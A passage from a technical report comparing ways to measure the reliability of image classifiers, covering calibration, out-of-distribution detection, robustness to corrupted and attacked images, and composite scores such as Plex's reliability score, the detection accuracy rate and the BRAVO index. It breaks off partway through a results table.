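A single probability estimate, if good enough, could in principle serve for both calibration and detection. The usual approach rejects an image if its detection score passes a threshold and otherwise ignores the score. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) instead converts the score into a logit for an extra class, "unknown", so that softmax divides the probability among the known classes and "unknown".

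For example, if the three-class sign reader has logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the logit for "unknown" is 2, then "stop" gets a probability of 0.83 and "unknown" gets 0.11. If the logit for "unknown" is 5, "stop" gets 0.26 and "unknown" gets 0.72. Unknown images now have a correct label, so a single ECE can cover both known and unknown images.

The method needs only known images for fitting. It relabels the 5 per cent with the most unusual detection scores as "unknown" and learns a curve that converts scores into logits. The table compares it with outright rejection, using the KNN score. All figures are percentages, and rejecting a known image counts as an error.

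| Test images | Error, rejection | Error, unified | ECE, rejection | ECE, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 27.4 | 27.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 72.7 | 73.7 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic) | 81.4 | 82.1 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| NINCO (near unknowns) | 73.3 | 68.2 | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| iNaturalist (far unknowns) | 58.5 | 51.1 | 19.6 | 14.6 |

The unified method did better on unknown classes but slightly worse on changed images of known ones, so the conflict between foggy signs and clear logos remained. With the other three detection scores, most changes were smaller. Even after the improvement, the system failed to reject 68 per cent of the near unknowns. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also point out that a network's output cannot reflect uncertainty about features the network has learned to ignore, and that adversarial examples exploit such features. A single probability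 estimate therefore cannot replace a certified radius.

In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) propose a newer method that gradually replaces the model's prediction with a cautious fallback as the input becomes more unusual. They argue that even a perfect detection score doesn't determine what the model should predict instead, so the designer has to choose the fallback. For a classifier, the default fallback covers only the known classes, so a pizzeria logo would still be labelled as a road sign, though probably with less confidence.

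An earlier approach changes the classifier itself. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues trained networks to estimate how likely an image would be under each class. These likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, so an image can fit none of the classes. On ImageNet, the networks were less overconfident than a ResNet-50 and could detect unfamiliar inputs without an extra detector. But they were slightly less accurate, needed about twice the computation, showed no better robustness to changed images, and were not immune to attacks.

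### Separate fields, add-on detectors and costly certificates

Researchers also report the measures separately for practical reasons, since different groups study changed images and unknown classes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes methods that deal with the two independently and calls for a single framework. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two groups work together, partly because training methods designed for robustness, such as AugMix, also improved detection.

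Many detectors are add-ons to an existing classifier, so a paper about a new detector may have no new calibration or robustness results. In the OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K, every add-on detector has the same accuracy, 76.18 per cent, because they all use the same ResNet-50. That network's ECE and mCE would also be the same in every row. The complete system can still behave differently, because the detector determines which images receive an answer. Measuring that difference requires a threshold, and AUROC is computed without one.

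Certification is reported separately because it takes so much computing time. At the 110 seconds per photograph that Cohen and colleagues needed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take about 64 days, and certifying their 3.75 million corrupted versions in ImageNet-C would take 13 years. Faster hardware shortens this. But the certificate applies only to the classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image, so to report all four measures for one system, researchers would also have to calculate its ECE, AUROC and mCE from votes, which again means classifying many copies of every test image.

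## PixMix and Plex: many scores side by side

Two papers from different research groups, PixMix (2021) and Plex (2022), each measured calibration, OOD detection and robustness on a single set of models. PixMix is a way of training image classifiers, and Plex is a family of large image and text models. Both are now dated, but the published results are detailed enough to check which conclusions a list of separate scores can support.

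### How PixMix works

Methods that improve one safety property often damage another, as Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues point out in *PIXMIX* (2021). They wanted a single training method that would improve all of them. PixMix blends training images with pictures that have an intricate structure. The group collected 14,230 fractals, which are patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales, and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images computed to activate part of a neural network as strongly as possible. For a photograph of a stop sign, the procedure is:

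1. In half of all cases, apply an ordinary alteration, such as a rotation.
2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
3. In each round, add or multiply in the pixel values of another picture, with random strength. This is either a fractal or feature visualisation, or a freshly altered copy of the same photograph.
4. Keep the label "stop".

### Five measures and the Pareto improvement

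Hendrycks and colleagues tested five properties. Earlier sections covered four of them: error on corrupted images, error under attack, calibration error and the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs. The fifth is prediction consistency, which they measured with the flip rate, the share of pairs of neighbouring frames in a gradually changing image sequence that receive different answers. If a sign reader labels five frames "stop", "stop", "no entry", "stop" and "stop", two of the four neighbouring pairs differ, so the flip rate is 50 per cent.

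Like the relative mCE, the flip rate can favour inaccurate models. In the group's ImageNet tests, the two networks trained on attacked images had the lowest flip rates, but they misclassified 37.2 and 45.5 per cent of undamaged photographs. The network with ordinary training misclassified 23.9 per cent.

The table gives CIFAR-100 results in per cent. The corruption error is the plain average, and the calibration error is the RMS version, measured on corrupted images.

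| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption error | 50.0 | 48.0 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| Flip rate | 10.7 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Error under attack | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
| Calibration error | 31.2 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 77.7 | 71.7 | 84.9 | 89.3 |

PixMix did better than ordinary training on all five measures. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one result gets better and none gets worse. Dominance in the Clinical Reliability Score is the same relation. Ranking PixMix above ordinary training doesn't require choosing weights for the measures, because any composite score that rewards better results on each measure will give the same ranking.

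Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so that an image might be labelled 70 per cent apple and 30 per cent bear. It cut the calibration error by more than half but lowered the AUROC by 6 points, so it was not a Pareto improvement. One possible explanation is that blended labels also lower the network's confidence on known images, which narrows the gap between known and unknown ones. Whether Mixup is better than ordinary training depends on how much calibration matters compared with detection, which the scores don't measure.

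Mixup's effect on calibration also depended on the images. It raised the calibration error from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent on undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 19.7 to 44.6 per cent on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R.

### Testing the claim that everything improved

Among the methods tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, only PixMix improved on ordinary training in every measure on all three datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it more broadly than their results support, as the first method to improve on ordinary training in every respect. AugMix also improved all five measures on CIFAR-100, and both AugMix and AutoAugment improved every measure in the main ImageNet results. On CIFAR-10, however, AugMix lowered the AUROC and AutoAugment raised the error under attack.

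A Pareto improvement can also be small. With PixMix, the network still misclassified 92.9 per cent of attacked images, down from 96.8 per cent. The attack was also weak, as it could change each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale, whereas one of the networks trained on attacked images was trained with changes of up to 8. With the same limit of 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero for every method tested, and the group left attacks out of its ImageNet results. An engineer would have to treat both the ordinary network and the PixMix network as undefended. The next section covers PixMix under a stronger attack.

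The gain in detection was large, but it came mostly from easy cases. The AUROC of 89.3 is an average over seven sets of unknown images: two kinds of random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes. Nearly all of these sets are very different from the training data, CIFAR-100, which contains mostly animals, plants and everyday objects. Hendrycks and colleagues broke the average down in a separate test, in which the known classes were types of scene.

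| Unknown images | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Two-valued noise | 47.7 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Other types of scene | 61.5 | 62.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 87.6 |

The three artificial sets account for 84 per cent of the rise in the average. PixMix made almost no difference on other types of scene, which are closest to the known classes.

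In later benchmarks, PixMix had mixed results on near unknowns, which are unknown images that resemble the known classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues found that it had the highest AUROC of any method on near unknowns for CIFAR-10, at 93.1 per cent. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested it on larger images, with confidence as the detection score. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, PixMix lowered the AUROC for near unknowns from 83.3 to 82.2 and slightly reduced accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, it raised the AUROC from 76.0 to 76.9. With ASH as the score, however, it lowered the AUROC for far unknowns on ImageNet-1K from 95.7 to 92.2.

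The gains on corrupted images were more reliable, but their size varied by type of corruption. On ImageNet-C, PixMix lowered the corruption errors for the three types of noise from around 79 to 52, but the error for glass blur only from 90 to 88. It also reduced the average error on Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions from 61.0 to 44.3 per cent. The largest drop, from 86 to 48 per cent, was for images overlaid with concentric waves. PixMix also overlays images with patterns, so this fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that altering training images helps most against corruptions that resemble the alterations.

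When Hendrycks and colleagues left out the fractals and feature visualisations and mixed CIFAR-100 images only with altered copies of themselves, they still got most of full PixMix's improvement over ordinary training in corruption error (34.1 per cent) and AUROC (86.5). The extra pictures mattered more for calibration and attacks. They cut the calibration error from 15.5 to 8.1 per cent. Without them, the error under attack was 96.7 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary training. With an older collection of black-and-white fractals, the error under attack rose to 98.2 per cent, so that version was not a Pareto improvement.

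### The ten tasks of Plex

In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Google and the University of Oxford expanded the list from five measures to ten types of task, with 40 datasets of images and text. They called the overall goal reliability and divided it into three areas.

| Area | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration; declining to answer doubtful cases; detecting unknown classes; matching the disagreement among human labellers |
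| Robust generalisation | Ordinary test data; known classes that look different; groups that were rare or missing in training |
| Adaptation | Choosing which examples people should label; learning from a few examples per class; calibration and detection after such learning |

Plex starts with a large model already trained on a huge collection of images or text and makes two changes to it. The first imitates an average over several networks with little extra computation, by letting the networks share most of their parameters. The second replaces the last layer with one that represents uncertainty better. Tran and colleagues wanted the model to do well without adjustments for each task, so they used its confidence as the default detection score.

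Plex cut the ECE roughly in half on average compared with the same large image model without these changes. It also raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which went from 0.929 to 0.954. With ImageNet as the known classes and scenes from Places365 as the unknown ones, the changes made little difference (0.828 to 0.831). Model size made a larger difference on this test, where the smallest version of Plex reached only 0.773. Some of the scenes may contain known classes, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found in a Places test set, so the AUROCs on this test may be too low.

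Plex could also do worse than earlier networks on familiar data but better on changed data. Tran and colleagues trained it to recognise an eye disease in scans from the United States. On other American scans, Plex was 90.0 per cent accurate, compared with 91.6 per cent for an earlier group of networks trained only on eye scans. On scans from India, taken with different equipment, Plex was 88.8 per cent accurate and the earlier group 87.6 per cent.

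Tran and colleagues also asked whether all these tasks measure the same underlying quality. Most of them largely did, since the models that had learned their original training data better also did better on these tasks. The correlation was 0.99 for detecting unknown classes, but much weaker for calibration.

### Plex's reliability score

Tran and colleagues reported most of their results separately, but they also computed a composite called the reliability score. It is the plain average of all the metrics, each put on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. ECE, for example, is converted to 100 − ECE. The score averages 139 metrics for image models and 54 for text models. They used it mainly to show that larger models were more reliable.

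A plain average gives every metric the same weight, so an area with many metrics counts for more, as the results for two image models show. A mixture of experts is a network that sends each part of an image through only some of its subnetworks.

| Model | Robust generalisation | Uncertainty | Adaptation | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 91.13 | 92.71 | 84.65 | 85.99 |
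| Mixture of experts | 90.52 | 91.97 | 85.75 | 86.76 |

The mixture of experts has the higher reliability score, although it did worse in two of the three areas. Both overall scores are close to the adaptation scores, which implies that adaptation makes up about 80 per cent of the total, probably because the adaptation tests use nine datasets, several numbers of examples per class and several metrics. With equal weights for the three areas, the standard network would lead by 89.50 to 89.41. The published ranking would be of little use to a carmaker whose sign reader will never have to learn new classes from a few examples.

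Calibration has little influence on the score. The ECE of these image models on ordinary images was generally below 2.5 per cent, so this metric contributes at least 97.5 points for nearly every model. Halving an ECE of 2.5 per cent on one dataset would raise the reliability score by less than 0.01.

Tran and colleagues also ranked the models on each metric and compared the distributions of ranks. Plex had the best average rank for both images and text. Ranks avoid the problem of different scales, but they don't show how large each difference is. The adaptation metrics also still outnumber the rest.

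### Later profiles and the missing measures

Papers on newer training methods still report separate scores. *IPMix* (2023) presents a successor to PixMix, measures the same five properties and reports better results. But it includes accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of known classes, under "anomaly detection". Tran and colleagues count the same set as a test of shift robustness, so readers have to check what each heading contains. *InstructMixup* (2026) reports errors on corrupted images for a network trained on ImageNet but ECE for networks trained on CIFAR-100. These scores support the training method, but together they do not describe any one classifier.

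Torch-Uncertainty, the programming library described earlier, makes it easier to compute many scores for the same model. Lafage and colleagues used it to compare a vision transformer with a deep ensemble, an average of three such networks. The ECE figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC, near (%) | AUROC, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 0.01 | 77.96 | 90.75 |
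| Deep ensemble | 82.19 | 0.03 | 78.76 | 92.05 |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 82.19 | 0.01 | 77.99 | 91.18 |

The ensemble was more accurate and better at detection but worse calibrated. Temperature scaling fixed its calibration but removed nearly all of its detection gain on near unknowns. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of a ResNet-50, temperature scaling raised the AUROC. Because the effect can go either way, engineers need to measure detection again after recalibrating a model.

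Lafage and colleagues found a similar conflict on road scenes, where the model labels every pixel. An ensemble of four networks had the best segmentation results and the highest AUROC, but its ECE was 1.58 per cent, against 0.51 per cent for a single network. BatchEnsemble, the more efficient kind of ensemble that Plex uses, had the best FPR95 but the worst segmentation results.

A network can also reach its best accuracy and its best calibration at different points in training. Torch-Uncertainty can save a separate copy of the network for each metric, or one copy that does best on a combination of metrics. Engineers can use the combination to choose a copy and still report its score on each metric separately.

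Even these long lists leave gaps, especially for deliberate attacks.

| Property | PixMix | Plex | Torch-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | ECE | ECE |
| OOD detection | AUROC | AUROC | AUROC, FPR95 |
| Shift robustness | Corruption error | Accuracy on several kinds of changed data | Corrupted test images supplied |
| Consistency | Flip rate | Accuracy across neighbouring video frames | None |
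| Accuracy under attack | Weak attack, CIFAR only | None | None |
| Certified radius | None | None | None |

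## The detection accuracy rate: one unit for every kind of test data

Plex's reliability score treats a point of accuracy, a point of AUROC and a point of calibration error as interchangeable. Spratling argues that averaging scores in different units is meaningless. For example, random guessing gives an accuracy of 2.5 per cent for a classifier of forty road signs, but an AUROC of 50 per cent for a detector. His benchmark uses one measure for every kind of test image, the detection accuracy rate (DAR), which is the share of images that the system handles correctly.

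He also objects that the usual scores don't describe one working system. Researchers normally calculate accuracy as if the classifier answered every image, although in use a detector would reject some of them. AUROC doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a system could have a high AUROC even if it gave a random label to every image it accepted.

### Judging a rejection by the label it prevents

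The rule behind the DAR comes from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). It is based on whether the classifier's label is right, or would have been right if the system had accepted the image.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System accepts the image | Correct | Error |
| System rejects the image | Error | Correct |

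Suppose the sign reader would label 80 of 100 signs correctly and misread the other 20. It accepts 76 of the 80 and rejects 12 of the 20. It has made 88 correct decisions, so its DAR is 88 per cent. For pizzeria logos every label is wrong, so the DAR is the share of logos that the system rejects. Zhu and colleagues instead report the detection error rate, which is 100 per cent minus the DAR.

Researchers dispute whether a detector should flag a foggy stop sign. Under this rule, it should do so only if the classifier would misread the sign. Ordinary detection tests count all known images as familiar, so a detector loses points for rejecting a misread one. Zhu and colleagues measured the difference this makes with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The FPR95 of plain confidence was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all known images counted as familiar, but 16.6 points better when only correctly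 classified images did.

They then compared nine detection scores on 45 classifiers and eight sets of images, and found that none consistently beat confidence by a wide margin. On VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average detection error rate was 31.8 per cent with confidence and 68.3 per cent with ViM, a score that combines features and logits. On Swin-B, a transformer, ViM was the best score, but it beat confidence by only 0.14 points.

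*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) also proposes that detectors look for images the deployed model would get wrong, whatever the cause. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly argues for a single test protocol covering all realistic sources of failure.

Some earlier measures for attacked images also allowed rejection, but Spratling considers them unsuitable for a general benchmark. One counts errors only among accepted images, so a system can score well by rejecting most attacked images, even those with imperceptible changes. With others, whether a rejection is acceptable depends on how much the image differs from the original, so a system that reads handwriting would be marked wrong for rejecting an unaltered but illegible letter.

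### Five types of image and one threshold

The test by Zhu and colleagues covered clean, corrupted and novel images, and Spratling extended it to five types of image. The table shows the images he used for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Type | Test images |
|---|---|
| Clean | The standard test set |
| Corrupt | CIFAR-10-C, with all corruptions at all severities |
| Adversarial | Images altered by AutoAttack, once with a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value (on the 0–255 scale) and once with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 |
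| Novel | Textures, house numbers and CIFAR-100 |
| Unrecognisable | Test images with shuffled pixels or scrambled wave patterns, random blobs, and random noise |

The detection score is the classifier's confidence. A single threshold, used for all five types of test data, accepts 95 per cent of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Zhu and colleagues set their threshold using correctly classified training images.

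The final score is the plain average of the five DARs. Averaging over types prevents a problem seen in Plex's reliability score, where the area with the most metrics dominated. Novel images count for one fifth of the score no matter how many sets of unknown images researchers add. Within each type, Spratling pools all the images, reasoning that the sets are similar in size, but the novel sets don't seem to be. The standard house-number test set has 26,032 images and the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000, so house numbers probably account for most of the novel score.

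### Five ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier

Spratling trained ResNet-18 networks in five ways, three times each. "Noise" means adding random noise to the training images. Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions altered to fool the network, and RegMixup is a variant of Mixup designed to help with corrupted images and unknown classes. The figures are DARs in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Corrupt | Adversarial | Novel | Unrecognisable | Mean |
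|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 |

PixMix has the highest mean, although it misclassifies nearly all attacked images. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested it with changes of at most 2 to each pixel value. With a limit of 8, its accuracy was zero, and under the Euclidean attack it was 1.3 per cent. Most of its adversarial DAR of 5.6 therefore comes from attacked images that the system rejected.

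RegMixup's accuracy was zero under both attacks, so all of its 14.8 comes from rejections. These figures may be too high, because AutoAttack searches for a change that produces a wrong label, whether or not the confidence passes the threshold. An attacker who knew about the threshold could probably find changes that the system would accept.

Adversarial training gave by far the best protection against attacks but did badly on unknown classes. The network accepted about 87 per cent of the unrecognisable images, so anyone could fool it with random patterns, without running an attack algorithm.

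### Why the scores for unknown classes look worse than AUROC

The same networks look much better at detecting unknown classes when the measure is AUROC. The AUROCs below are percentages, each an unweighted average over the image sets of one type.

| Training | Novel, AUROC | Novel, DAR | Unrecognisable, AUROC | Unrecognisable, DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 74.6 | 92.7 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial | 83.2 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 13.3 |
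| PixMix | 96.4 | 88.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Part of the difference arises because the AUROC and the DAR have different scales. If unknown images had the same distribution of confidences as correctly classified clean ones, the AUROC would be about 50 per cent. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of those clean images would also accept 95 per cent of the unknown ones, so the DAR would be 5 per cent. The adversarially trained network's DAR of 13.3 per cent is therefore slightly better than chance.

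AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including many that would reject a large share of known images. The DAR depends on one threshold that the system could plausibly use. For unknown classes it is close to 100 minus FPR95 (in the version where known images count as positive), except that misclassified known images are not used to set the threshold. Spratling concludes that the usual measures grossly overestimate how well detectors would work in practice. The size of the overestimate depends on how many known images a system can acceptably reject.

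For known classes, the DAR is often higher than accuracy because it counts a misclassified input as a success if the system rejects it. On corrupted images, ordinary training on CIFAR-100 gave an accuracy of 49.7 per cent and a DAR of 67.6 per cent.

### Different averages, different winners

The five results can be averaged because they share a unit, but there is more than one way to do so. The next table compares three rules. The first is Spratling's, and the other two columns were calculated from his figures for this report. The harmonic mean of five numbers is 5 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which makes one very low number hard to offset.

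| Training | Mean of all five | Mean without unrecognisable images | Harmonic mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0 | 63.1 | 15.0 |
| Noise | 62.4 | 63.9 | **53.3** |
| Adversarial | 59.5 | **71.0** | 37.3 |
| PixMix | **74.3** | 68.0 | 22.4 |
| RegMixup | 69.9 | 64.9 | 43.1 |

A different method ranks first under each rule. PixMix beats adversarial training by almost 15 points on the plain mean, but loses on the harmonic mean, 22 to 37, because it scores 5.6 on attacked images. Leaving out unrecognisable images moves adversarial training from last place to first.

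A plain mean suits a system whose strengths can make up for its weaknesses. If an attacker can choose the type of image, the weakest result matters most, so the harmonic mean is a better guide. But it can depend heavily on small differences between very low scores. With a threshold that accepts 99 per cent of correctly classified clean images, PixMix is again slightly ahead of adversarial training, with a harmonic mean of 9.7 compared with 9.1.

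Each DAR is a share of correct decisions, so engineers can weight it by how often they expect their camera to encounter that type of image. For a mix of 95 per cent clean, 4 per cent corrupted and 1 per cent novel images, PixMix would handle 92.6 per cent correctly and ordinary training 92.5 per cent. PixMix's 11-point lead in the equally weighted mean comes mainly from types of image that are absent from this mix.

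### RobustBench models on the same test

Spratling also rescored highly ranked models from RobustBench's separate lists for attacked and corrupted images, using weights available in November 2024. The table shows five of the 16 models, all trained to resist attacks. "Max-norm" attacks limit the change to each pixel value, and Euclidean attacks limit the total change.

| Known classes | Model | Attack | Clean | Corrupt | Adversarial | Novel | Unrecognisable | Mean |
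|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Euclidean | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | Max-norm | 92.1 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 60.1 | 22.4 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | Max-norm | 80.4 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | Max-norm | 76.0 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-L | Max-norm | 79.8 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 99.0 | 76.2 |

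The WideResNet for CIFAR-100, RobustBench's top model under max-norm attacks, was wrong on about 94 per cent of unrecognisable images. A CIFAR-10 network trained against Euclidean attacks had the highest mean of any model, 77.4. XCiT-L12, a transformer in ninth place on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, had the highest mean of the six CIFAR-100 models, but it scored below Spratling's own PixMix network, which had a mean of 64.6 and about a tenth as many parameters. If the harmonic mean were used instead, XCiT-L12 would lead by 56 to 35.

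Spratling suggests that much of the effort put into adversarial robustness may have been wasted, because an attacker can simply present images of unknown classes, but his results support a narrower conclusion. The two attack-trained WideResNets for CIFAR-100 resist attacks much better than his own adversarially trained network, with adversarial DARs of 64.0 and 62.3 against 48.9. They are hardly better at rejecting unrecognisable images, with 5.9 and 8.0 against 4.3. Not every model has this weakness, since XCiT-L12 rejected 60 per cent of such images and both attack-trained ImageNet models rejected more than 95 per cent. Engineers could also add a separate detector. Spratling mentions using one model to reject unknown classes and another to classify the rest, but did not test this.

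The ImageNet-1K scores for novel images may be too low. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects in two of the three image sets, Textures and ImageNet-O, and Spratling's scoring counts accepting such an image as an error even if the classifier recognises the object.

### Other detectors and a 99 per cent threshold

Spratling repeated the test with the largest logit, the energy score and GEN, a newer score calculated from the softmax probabilities, to check whether the results depended on using confidence as the score. PixMix had the highest mean with all four scores on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its CIFAR-10 mean stayed between 73.5 and 74.3. The ranking of the other methods changed a little, and some individual results changed a lot. For example, ordinary training scored 62.6 on unrecognisable images when using confidence and 77.7 when using the largest logit.

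Raising the threshold's acceptance rate from 95 to 99 per cent also kept PixMix in first place, but lowered most scores. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the DAR for novel images fell from 74.6 to 39.0 and the mean DAR from 63.0 to 48.1. A mean DAR is therefore useful for comparing models at the same threshold, but is hard to interpret if the threshold is not given.

### Calibration, certificates and the cost of errors

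The DAR doesn't measure calibration. Halving all of a network's confidences would also halve the threshold, so the system would accept the same images. The DAR also doesn't involve certified radii, because the adversarial score covers only the images that AutoAttack produced.

The DAR also counts both kinds of error equally, although for a car, accepting a misread stop sign is usually worse than rejecting a correctly read one. Because a rejected mistake counts as much as a right answer, a weak classifier can beat a stronger one. The sign reader with a DAR of 88 gave the right answer for 76 of 100 signs. Another reader might label only 40 correctly, accept 38 of them, and reject 55 of its 60 mistakes. Its DAR would be 93, although it would give only 38 right answers.

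Another limitation is that one score has to detect both misread signs and unknown objects. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores with separate thresholds, and the system accepts an image only if it passes both. Precision is the share of accepted images that are known and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all known images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Its measure, DS-F1, is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall that any pair of thresholds can achieve. DS-F1 covers clean images and unknown classes, but not corrupted or attacked images.

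DS-F1 can never be lower than the best result with either score alone, because an evaluator can always set the other threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so the size of the gain is what matters. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, confidence alone reached 67.4 per cent with near unknowns and 57.0 per cent with far ones. The best second score raised these to 67.7 and 59.2 per cent. With confidence as the only score, PixMix did no better than ordinary training, reaching 66.7 and 57.1 per cent. This test contains no unrecognisable images, which account for most of PixMix's lead on CIFAR-100 in Spratling's benchmark.

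DS-F1 is also optimistic, because it uses the thresholds that work best on the test images. To see what happens when engineers have to choose thresholds in advance, Li and colleagues chose them with CIFAR-10 as the unknown images and then tested on handwritten digits. The two scores together reached 26.0 per cent, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the two scores together would have reached 31.9.

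## The BRAVO index: a harmonic mean for road-scene models

Unlike the DAR, the BRAVO index includes calibration, which it combines with shift robustness and OOD detection in one number from 0 to 100. It ranks the entries in a challenge that researchers at valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo, and other institutions launched in June 2024. The models label every pixel of a street scene with one of 19 classes, such as road, person or traffic sign, a task called semantic segmentation. The index does not cover deliberate attacks or certified radii.

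### Two tracks and six sets of street scenes

The 2024 challenge attracted nearly 100 submissions in two tracks. In Track 1, teams could train their models only on Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled urban scenes, but they could start from a network pretrained on other images, as the winners did. In Track 2, teams could combine several datasets from a fixed list, some of them computer-generated.

The organisers tested every model on six sets of images.

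| Test set | Content | Score it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real scenes in fog, rain and snow, and at night | Semantic |
| Out-of-context | 329 Cityscapes images with replaced backgrounds | Semantic |
| Synflare | 308 Cityscapes images with added light flares | Semantic |
| Synrain | 500 Cityscapes images with added raindrops on the lens | Semantic |
| SMIYC | Real scenes with objects rarely seen on roads | OOD |
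| Synobjs | 656 Cityscapes images with inserted unknown objects | Both |

For each image, a team submits one file with the predicted class of every pixel and another with the confidence in that class. The benchmark therefore uses the same confidence values to test calibration, find mislabelled pixels and detect unknown objects. The semantic score leaves out pixels that no model could label correctly, such as those covered by an unknown object or hidden behind the brightest part of a flare.

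According to the organisers' page, *BRAVO Challenge* (2024), confidences need to be comparable only within one test set, with ACDC's four conditions counted separately. A model therefore has to give an unknown object on a clear road lower confidence than the other pixels in the same set, but not lower confidence than a stop sign in fog in another set. A car would normally need one confidence threshold for both cases.

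### The nine measures

Segmentation researchers usually measure accuracy by the mean intersection over union (mIoU). Suppose a traffic sign covers 100 pixels, and the model labels 120 pixels "traffic sign", 80 of them correctly. The two areas overlap in 80 pixels and together cover 140, so the intersection over union is 80 ÷ 140, or 57 per cent. The mIoU averages this figure over all classes. The 60 mislabelled pixels would hardly change the share of correct pixels in a two-million-pixel image, but mIoU gives small classes such as signs the same weight as roads.

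The semantic score combines mIoU, one measure of calibration (ECE) and four measures of discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correctly labelled pixels above mislabelled ones. The four are AUROC, FPR95 and the areas under two precision-recall curves, AUPR-Error and AUPR-Success. AUPR-Error measures how well low confidence identifies mislabelled pixels, and AUPR-Success measures how well high confidence identifies correctly labelled ones.

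The OOD score also uses AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), but to measure how well low confidence identifies the pixels of unknown objects.

### A harmonic mean of harmonic means

The organisers replace ECE and FPR95 with 1 − ECE and 1 − FPR95, so that higher is better for every measure. They then take harmonic means at both levels:

semantic = 6 ÷ (1/mIoU + 1/(1 − ECE) + 1/AUROC + 1/(1 − FPR95) + 1/AUPR-Success + 1/AUPR-Error)

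OOD = 3 ÷ (1/AUROC + 1/(1 − FPR95) + 1/AUPRC)

BRAVO index = 2 × semantic × OOD ÷ (semantic + OOD)

The winning model had a semantic score of 69.8 and an OOD score of 88.1, so its BRAVO index was 2 × 69.8 × 88.1 ÷ (69.8 + 88.1), or 77.9. The index gives the two scores the same formal weight although one has six measures and the other three, so it avoids the imbalance in Plex's reliability score. But it still mixes quantities with different chance levels, which is why Spratling objected to such averages.

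### Results

*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the simple approach that won. The winners started with DINOv2, an image model that Meta pretrained without labels on a large image collection. They added a single linear layer to convert its features into class logits and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They used the ordinary softmax probability as the confidence.

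The table shows selected Track 1 results. HMSA is a segmentation network that performs well on ordinary street scenes. Ensemble C, from McGill University, averages HMSA with two networks of a different design, Mask2Former. The last column, calculated here for comparison, is the arithmetic mean of the two scores.

| Model | Semantic | OOD | BRAVO index | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large (winner) | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
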